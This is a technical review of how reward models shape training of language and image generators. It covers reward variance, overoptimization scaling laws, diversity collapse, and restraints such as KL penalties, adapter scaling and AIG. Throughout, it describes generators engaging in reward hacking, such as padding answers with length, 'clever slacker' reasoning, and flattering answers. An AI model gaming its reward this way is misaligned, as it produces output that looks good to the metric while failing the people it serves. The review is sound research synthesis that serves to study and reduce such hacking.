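We can see why this matters in a very simple generator, which has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible output. Raising an output's logit makes that output more likely. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of output $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

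where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If every likely output scores close to the average, every gradient is close to zero, even if the scores are in exactly the right order.

In this invented example, a generator gives four answers (A, B, C and D) to a question, each 25% of the time. The careful reward model below ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, but the gaps between its rewards are tiny. The bold one gets two pairs wrong (A against B, and C against D), so its accuracy is 67%, but its gaps are large. The shares show how often the generator gives each answer after one training step with a step size of 4.

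| Answer | True quality | Careful model's score | Share after one step | Bold model's score | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 24.6% | 0.2 | 17% |
| B | 1 | 0.51 | 24.9% | 0.0 | 14% |
| C | 2 | 0.52 | 25.1% | 1.0 | 38% |
| D | 3 | 0.53 | 25.4% | 0.8 | 31% |

The bold model is less accurate, but it improves the generator faster at first. Average quality starts at 1.5 and after one step is 1.83 with the bold model and 1.51 with the careful one. Training with the careful model would take nearly 30 steps to reach 1.83. If training continued indefinitely, however, the generator would learn to give only answer C with the bold model and only D, the best answer, with the careful one.

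A KL penalty can make the bold model's advantage permanent, because the penalty is equally strong for both reward models while the reward gaps they assign between outputs differ. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained generator has an average quality of 1.62 with the careful model and 2.12 with the bold one.

In this example, the developer could fix the careful model by multiplying all its scores by 30. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their argument isn't only about differences in scale. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model uses most of its range on outputs the generator almost never produces. If the careful model also scored gibberish at 0 and a brilliant essay at 1, its scale would already look normal, but the four likely answers would still be only 0.01 apart.

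GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which would remove much of this disadvantage for a reward model whose small score differences are all correct. But real reward models also make small errors, and GRPO magnifies those too, as it did with the judge models' nearly equal scores.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for ordinary language models, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with other factors held fixed. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They showed that low variance limits how fast the gradient can grow, as well as making it weak at the start. Without that limit, the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

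They proved two further results for simple generators with one logit per output. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a very high score to one good output. Second, the best reward model depends on the generator, since the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one generator's outputs but nearly identical scores to another's. They point out that these results don't make accuracy harmful, and that accurate reward models are usually less open to reward hacking.

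### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality cheaply. Five of the rewards came from reward models trained on different mixtures of two kinds of answer pairs. One kind came from the generator itself, and the other came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. The sixth reward was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores reduced and its rankings unchanged, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself.

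| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on no own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
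| ArmoRM with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with reduced gaps was perfectly accurate, but it improved the generator more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned rewards raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

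After one pass of training, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the generator's own answers, and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy hurts, because they cover only a handful of rewards, including the one built to be perfectly accurate and slow. The five learned reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the generator's own answers, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The reward with reduced gaps is the best evidence that variance matters, because it changed only the gaps.

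The table also shows that the usual accuracy test can be misleading. Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the generator's own answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the generator's answers, which it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained generators poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

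A second experiment used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. No reward model was best for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every generator and rose the most during training, but they were inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match.

### Nearly tied outputs

Small gaps cause a different problem in Xu's "Policy Cliff" analysis, which concerns the behaviour that would earn the most reward, however long training takes to reach it. The analysis treats writing as a series of actions. It gives each action a value, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards that can follow, with a reward $t$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no action's best achievable value changes by more than

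$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The values therefore change smoothly with the reward, but the best action can switch suddenly, as it did in the example of the candid and flattering answers. An accuracy test may not reveal the risk of such a switch. Suppose one version of a reward model scores a concise answer 0.800 and a rambling one 0.799, and the next version swaps those scores. The two versions favour opposite behaviour but could have almost identical accuracy, because they rank only this pair differently.

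Such ties are likely when a reward covers only part of what people want. If the reward for a maths problem depends only on the final answer, correct answers tie whether the reasoning behind them is clear, muddled or invented. Xu calls a model that exploits this a "clever slacker". Because small changes in reward can break a tie, developers can also add a small penalty for length or a small bonus for correct formatting to favour the behaviour they want.

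A stronger KL penalty softens the switch more. If the base model gives the concise and rambling answers equally often, changing the version lowers the concise answer's share from 50.2% to 49.8% at $\beta = 0.1$, but from 73% to 27% at $\beta = 0.001$.

Xu's analysis predicts that small gaps in reward cause abrupt changes, while the variance argument from Razin and colleagues predicts slow ones. Both can be true because Xu describes the optimum and Razin and colleagues describe how quickly training approaches it. A generator trained briefly on nearly tied scores may hardly change, while one trained for a very long time could end up on either side of the cliff. It's hard to say how often real models reach that point. Some of the findings that Xu explains this way are disputed, including Wen and colleagues' results on misleading answers.

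### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Larger reward models are usually more accurate, so training the same generator with reward models of several sizes is a practical way to test the common assumption that a more accurate reward model trains a better generator. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report with four reward models built on the Qwen2.5 family of language models. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, then used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter generator with the same recipe.

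| Reward model's parameters | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% |

The generator trained with the largest reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, had the best score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, after the scores were adjusted for answer length and formatting. The generator trained with the smallest reward model had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, so its score depended heavily on this adjustment. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

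The differences were smaller on tasks with a definite answer. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME maths competition was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, and results on coding tests differed by less than 1%.

Like RewardDance's results for images, these results support using a better reward model, but they don't show that RewardBench accuracy is the right way to choose one. Wang and colleagues found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a higher ArenaHard score. They suggest that most of their reward models scored so close to the top of RewardBench that the remaining differences between them meant little, and that how easily a generator could exploit each one mattered more. The larger reward models also tended to be more accurate, so they may have helped for reasons that RewardBench doesn't measure.

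### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To compare the reward models, they put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes from users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs instead of from scores. The base model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the better output in the pair, and one of the others became the worse.

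The accuracy figures below come from pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to questions on maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs | Trained model's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 69% | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 62% | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 60% | 1,204 |
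| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 64% | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 61% | 1,189 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1,178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 61% | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 56% | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 63% | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 61% | 1,172 |

Four of the nine reward models gave no measurable improvement, including three of the four largest. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model gave clearly better results than the 20-billion-parameter version, even though it was slightly less accurate on these pairs. Size is therefore a poor predictor of improvement when the reward models also differ in their training data. The best result was a lead of 38 points over the base model, a moderate gain that corresponds to winning about 55% of votes.

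Among these already strong reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse generators. The best predictor of a generator's final results was the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of Chatbot Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their measures and the final results. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as hard prompts or maths, predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. They suggest this is because a generator can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

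The study covered only nine reward models, so its correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also had many measures to choose from. The votes used to predict the results, the votes that decided them, and most of the training prompts all came from the same site. The study therefore mainly supports testing a reward model with the kinds of prompts and users the trained model will have.

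### The same benchmark with selection and with training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests that the value of accuracy depends on how the developer uses the reward. It introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, in which the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four on most questions. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier tests.

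The first test used best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question, and each reward model chose one. The average quality of a reward model's chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but extra accuracy made little difference above a fairly modest level. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to average scores close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data.

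The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the generator. Some of these were among the most accurate on the benchmark, yet they often failed to improve the generator. For instance, training Tulu with a reward model built on Llama Instruct worked poorly, although Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

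Selection and training use the reward differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. PPO uses the size of those gaps, and it keeps changing the generator, so the reward model soon scores outputs unlike those in the benchmark.

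The theory may also explain why the starting model matters, since a reward model can give widely spread scores to one generator's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. Measuring the reward variance of the mismatched reward models on Tulu's answers would test this.

Malik and colleagues advise developers who train with PPO to train their own reward model instead of downloading a high-scoring one. The developers would use the high-scoring model's data and training method but start from a model related to their generator. This takes more work than picking the top entry on a leaderboard, though the leaderboard is still a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model that will only pick the best of several finished answers.

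## Is the fault in the reward or in how hard it is optimised?

When training on a reward damages a generator, a developer can look for a better reward or train less on the current one. When Clark and colleagues' generators collapsed to nearly identical images, they took this as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards, and argued that finding such deficiencies efficiently helps to fix them. On this view, a good enough reward would eliminate reward hacking. The opposing view starts from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It holds that every computable reward is a proxy and that enough optimisation will eventually make any of them unreliable, so limiting optimisation matters more than which reward is chosen.

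Part of this disagreement comes from using one name for two failures. A perfect reward would rule out reward hacking but not diversity collapse.

### True reward against distance from the base model

The main evidence for limiting optimisation comes from language models. Measuring true quality at many points during training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers, which was not used in the optimisation.

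They measured distance from the base model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. For reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

and for best-of-N sampling it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and a larger $b$ means that the gains wear off sooner. Both curves rise to a peak, where the slope is zero, and then fall. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-N formula, fitted on samples of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

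The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The table applies their formula to two imaginary proxies with $a = 1$.

| KL divergence from the base model | Gold gain, smaller proxy ($b = 0.5$) | Gold gain, larger proxy ($b = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
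| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

With the smaller proxy, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7, and by 64 the model is worse than it was before training. With the larger proxy, the gold score peaks at about 20, with a gain of 1.79 instead of 1.36. The experiments therefore partly support both views, since further optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but a better reward delayed the decline and raised the peak.

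More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also worked out a case that counts against the strong form of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected true gain is

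$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} \times \text{the proxy gain}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1, and a proxy gain of 20 brings a true gain of 10. The noise halves the gain but never makes the true score fall. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a more systematic error in the proxy. They suspect that this error mostly occurs when the model's outputs move outside the proxy's training data, where the proxy may, for instance, keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. That is a specific fault in the reward, which developers can try to correct.

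One correction is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy as the model trains. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new proxy restarts the curve. If $k$ proxies each cover an equal share of the distance, the final gold score is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single proxy. For the smaller proxy in the table, covering $d = 4$ (a KL divergence of 16) in four stages would raise the gain from 1.23 to 4.0. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail when the stages become very short.

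The gold model also makes the experiment favour the proxies more than real conditions would. It is a reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model's labels, but not how far those labels differ from what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape for direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

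### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance from the base model. The penalty raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

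In the Flow-GRPO runs with an object detector, the penalty did preserve image quality at the same detection accuracy. The two results may be compatible because the experiments hold different things constant. If a penalised run earns more proxy reward per unit of distance from the base model, it can reach a given proxy score while staying closer to that model. Past the peak of the gold curve, staying closer means a higher gold score. A penalty could therefore look useless when we compare runs at equal distance but useful when we compare them at equal reward, even if the same curve describes both runs.

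The detector may also behave differently from Gao and colleagues' proxies, which stood for overall quality, because it takes no account of blur.

### Images that become nearly identical

The best-documented result of training an image generator too long is a loss of variety. When Clark and colleagues trained for a higher aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly the same.

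They tried two remedies. One was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the aesthetic scorer each time it scores an image. Even with a dropout rate of 0.95, the images collapsed. The other was an extra reward for differences between images in the same training batch. Comparing every pair would have been slow, so they matched each image with one partner by reversing the order of the batch. They measured the differences by pixel distance and by LPIPS, but neither version was satisfactory. A large weight on LPIPS made the images differ more, but it also lowered their aesthetic scores and made them overly stylised.

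How the images were paired may have contributed. The reward counts differences between images for different prompts as well as for the same prompt, so a model can earn some of it by making its cats look less like its dogs, without giving a user who asks for dogs any more variety.

### The proof that collapse is inevitable

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) rejects Clark and colleagues' diagnosis. It argues that the collapse comes from maximising average reward and would happen with any reward. It proves that, without a penalty, the model with the highest average reward produces only the highest-scoring image, or images tied for it, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues had made the same point about language models.

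The proof also explains why dropout failed. Each random choice of disabled units gives a slightly different scorer, and over many steps the generator trains on their average. That average is a fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image, so the generator collapses to that image instead.

Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, but what they prove inevitable is the loss of variety. The proof doesn't say that the surviving image will be bad. It also relies on several assumptions:

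- The model can represent any distribution. Real training changes a limited set of weights, although Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse when they trained only small adapters.
- Training has no penalty for leaving the base model. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps some probability on every image that the base model can make.
- The reward isn't flat at its maximum. If many different images tie for the highest score, the optimum can include all of them.
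- The reward scores one image at a time. Zhang and Tzeng's reward for an even mix of skin tones scored a group of pictures, so the best group was a varied one.

Of the theorem's assumptions, the one about ties matters most when choosing a reward. It usually holds for preference and aesthetic scores, but not for an object detector with a capped score. So the amount of collapse to expect depends on the kind of reward, even under a theorem meant to show that the reward is not at fault.

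### Scaling back, stopping early and penalties

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of restraining a generator in their larger runs, which took 10,000 steps of 16 images each. They used HPSv2 as the reward and PickScore to check whether the images had really improved.

1. For early stopping, they tested checkpoints saved at different points in one run.
2. For the KL penalty, they trained several models with different penalty weights. The penalty compared the base and trained models' noise predictions at the last denoising step.
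3. For adapter scaling, they took the finished model and multiplied its adapter by a number below 1. Multiplying by 0 gives back the base model, and multiplying by 1 leaves the trained model unchanged.

Adapter scaling gave the best trade-off between the two scores. It also lets a developer try many strengths after a single training run. Clark and colleagues scaled the adapter by 0.75 for sample pictures from their three-reward model.

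Jena and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Near the end of training, suppose that the loss is roughly a bowl with its lowest point at the trained weights. Adding a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from the original weights shifts the lowest point to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\Delta,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\Delta$ is the adapter. Scaling by 0.75 is then equivalent to having trained with $\alpha = 1/3$. The penalty measures distance in a particular way, counting changes more heavily in directions where they affect the reward most. The bowl is a reasonable picture close to the trained weights but a doubtful one all the way back to the base model.

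The advantage of adapter scaling may not hold for other rewards and measures. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, then measured how much variety each model kept for a given reward. On PickScore, adapter scaling tended to beat the KL penalty. On HPSv2, the KL penalty seemed to do better, the reverse of Clark and colleagues' result for that reward. The two groups measured different things, since a model's pictures can score well on PickScore without being varied. Still, a developer can't assume that the best restraint for one reward is also best for another.

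The right penalty weight also depended on the generator. SDXL made good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights, each in a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

To measure variety, they compared 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts with the base model's. Recall measures how much of the base model's range the trained model still covers, but it also falls if the trained model has only moved to a new style. They therefore added a spectral distance, which compares how widely the two sets of images spread out and ignores where they are centred. A model that turned every photograph into an oil painting but kept the same range of poses and backgrounds should do much better on this measure than on recall.

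### Leaving the early steps to the base model

A penalty or a scaled adapter restrains all the denoising steps alike, although the early ones settle the layout and the later ones mostly add detail. Jena and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions in changing proportions:

$$f_t = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}} + (1 - \gamma(t))\, f_{\text{trained}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end of generation. The base model therefore sets the layout, which can still vary widely, and the trained model finishes the picture. This method, called annealed importance guidance (AIG), kept more variety at a given reward than adapter scaling or the KL penalty did for the models trained on PickScore. Its advantage was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2.

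In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred AIG's images to those of the unrestrained model for both diversity and quality. The study didn't include adapter scaling or the KL penalty, so the comparison with those methods relies on automatic scores.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, replaced the gradual mixture with a switch, in which the base model handles the first steps and the trained model handles the rest. They found that a model trained with ordinary ReFL needed at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, probably because it had learned to raise the reward from the early steps. They therefore developed ImageReFL, which mostly trains the model on real photographs with noise added. This teaches the model to finish an image whose layout it didn't generate. To limit overfitting, they also used the original diffusion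 training loss and added one training step of ordinary ReFL after every three of the new kind. After this training, the model needed only the last 10 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL.

The table gives their results for SDXL. Diversity is the average difference between images made for the same prompt, measured with a vision network called DINO.

| Reward | Method | Score on the training reward | ImageReward | Diversity |
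|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| HPSv2.1 | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
| HPSv2.1 | ReFL with a switch | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| HPSv2.1 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 |
| PickScore | ReFL | 24.71 | 1.382 | 0.122 |
| PickScore | ReFL with AIG | 24.30 | 1.120 | 0.206 |
| PickScore | ReFL with a switch | 24.45 | 1.357 | 0.217 |
| PickScore | ImageReFL | 24.60 | 1.423 | 0.209 |

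With both rewards, ImageReFL restored much of the variety that ordinary ReFL had lost. It scored slightly lower than ReFL on the training reward but higher on ImageReward, which was not used in training. This suggests that some of ReFL's extra reward had brought no real improvement. AIG also restored variety but clearly lowered ImageReward. That drop fits less well with Jena and colleagues' finding that people saw quality improve.

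Sorokin and colleagues then asked 20 people to compare rows of images from ImageReFL and ReFL, and collected 4,800 votes across all their comparisons. ImageReFL won on diversity for both generators and both rewards, with win rates from 68.5% to 77.3%. On attractiveness, its win rate with Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 73.3% for models trained on PickScore but only 45.9% for models trained on HPSv2.1. With SDXL, it was about 70% for either reward.

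With these methods, a developer can avoid much of the collapse without changing the reward, but must keep two sets of weights. A model that controls only the last few steps also can't do much about a missing object. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this second limit for AIG, which assumes that every layout the base model produces has a high-scoring version nearby. That assumption is reasonable when the reward mainly changes the style, but not when it concerns the number of objects or their positions.

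### Gradient access and early rewards

Some researchers think the training algorithm determines how much damage a flawed reward does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that policy gradient methods are less prone to over-optimisation than methods that backpropagate through the reward, but need more samples. A plausible reason is that backpropagation pushes the generator directly towards changes that raise the score, including ones no person would value, while a policy gradient method can exploit a flaw only after the generator happens to produce a sample that scores well because of it.

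They blame over-optimisation partly on giving a single reward at the end of generation. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network called a critic to predict the final reward from the half-finished image $x_t$. The signal for each denoising step is the difference between the real reward and the prediction:

$$T(x_t, c) = R(x_0, c) - \hat{R}(x_t, c).$$

An extended version, TDPO-R, also resets part of the critic at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the critic's active neurons seemed to overfit to early training, while its dormant ones seemed to protect against over-optimisation. This was surprising because earlier reinforcement learning research had found dormant neurons harmful.

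They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards, and judged over-optimisation mainly by whether a model trained on one reward also improved on others. TDPO-R did better than existing methods by this standard. But in Yan and colleagues' later comparison, TDPO without the resets came last of the four standard algorithms on both ImageReward and diversity. Both papers proposed their own methods, so neither is a neutral test.

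### The same reward with positive and negative words

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory* makes the strongest claim that training can neutralise a flawed reward. It reports that popular scorers have known colour biases, with HPSv2 favouring reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. Its method, SRPO, has two parts.

The first part, Direct-Align, uses the reward to train the early denoising steps as well as the later ones. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the model remove a small part of it, and removes the rest by calculation. This makes even a very noisy image clear enough to score.

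The second part changes the score. HPSv2.1 compares an image's list of numbers $f(x)$ with the text's list. SRPO adds a wanted quality to the prompt, such as "realistic", and computes one score, then adds an unwanted quality and computes another. The reward is the difference:

$$r = f(x) \cdot (C_{\text{wanted}} - C_{\text{unwanted}}).$$

If a red tint raises both scores by 0.02, the subtraction cancels the increase. Some of the bias remains if the tint raises one score more than the other.

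*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* compared five training methods on FLUX.1-dev, all using HPSv2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
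| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

SRPO's human ratings are impressive, but nearly all the benefit in this experiment came from changing the reward, so the ratings don't show that better optimisation made HPSv2.1 safe. SRPO in effect trained on a new reward built from the old scorer. It raised the difference between the scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" from 0.463 to 0.505 and left the HPSv2.1 score itself unchanged. Direct-Align kept the ordinary reward and changed only the training method, and its images were rated excellent for realism less often than the base model's.

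The table also counts against the idea that policy gradients are safer. ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPSv2.1 score, and DanceGRPO, the only policy gradient method of the three, lost the most object accuracy on GenEval. However, the researchers wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and DanceGRPO used at least 20 times as much GPU time.

The claim that SRPO avoids reward hacking with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 rests on sample images. Its main run lasted about ten minutes on 32 GPUs, too short to show what longer training would do. The table also has no measure of variety across seeds.

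A smaller experiment shows that the training method matters when the reward stays the same. Using Direct-Align with PickScore, the researchers trained one model on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, one on the last quarter and one on all of it. Annotators compared the three models' images for 200 prompts and marked the worst one if it looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. The model trained on the last quarter had the most images marked.

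AIG and ImageReFL use the trained model only for the later steps, which protects variety in layout because the early steps decide it. This experiment looked for damage to colour and texture, which the later steps decide, so its result only seems to conflict with those methods. Moving the training from one part of the process to another may exchange one kind of damage for the other.

### Different rewards at the same distance

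To separate the effect of a reward from the effect of training hard on it, we need to compare rewards at the same distance from the base model. Sorokin and colleagues' experiments come fairly close to this for images, because they trained the same generators on HPSv2.1 and PickScore with the same settings. After ordinary ReFL, SDXL kept less variety with PickScore (0.122) than with HPSv2.1 (0.153), while on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the two scores were similar, at 0.179 and 0.172. But equal training time doesn't guarantee equal distance, so SDXL may have lost more variety with PickScore only because it moved further from the base model.

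Gao and colleagues did measure distance, for rewards that differed in size. Since $a$ was the same for every proxy in their reinforcement learning runs, the formula gives the difference in gold score between two proxies at the same distance as

$$(b_1 - b_2)\, d \log d.$$

This difference grows with $d$. In the example with two imaginary proxies, it is zero at a KL divergence of 1, about 0.14 at 4 and about 1.7 at 64. The formula isn't reliable very close to the base model. If the same pattern holds for other rewards, developers need a much better reward for heavy training than for light training, where a mediocre one can be enough.

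The pattern might not carry over to rewards of different kinds. Gao and colleagues' proxies all learned from the same gold model, so they approximated the same target with varying accuracy. An aesthetic score and an object detector have different targets, and at the same KL divergence, training on one may have changed the style while training on the other changed the number of objects. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the reward, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different training methods. In their experiments, best-of-N reached its peak gold score at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, but the two methods looked far more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.
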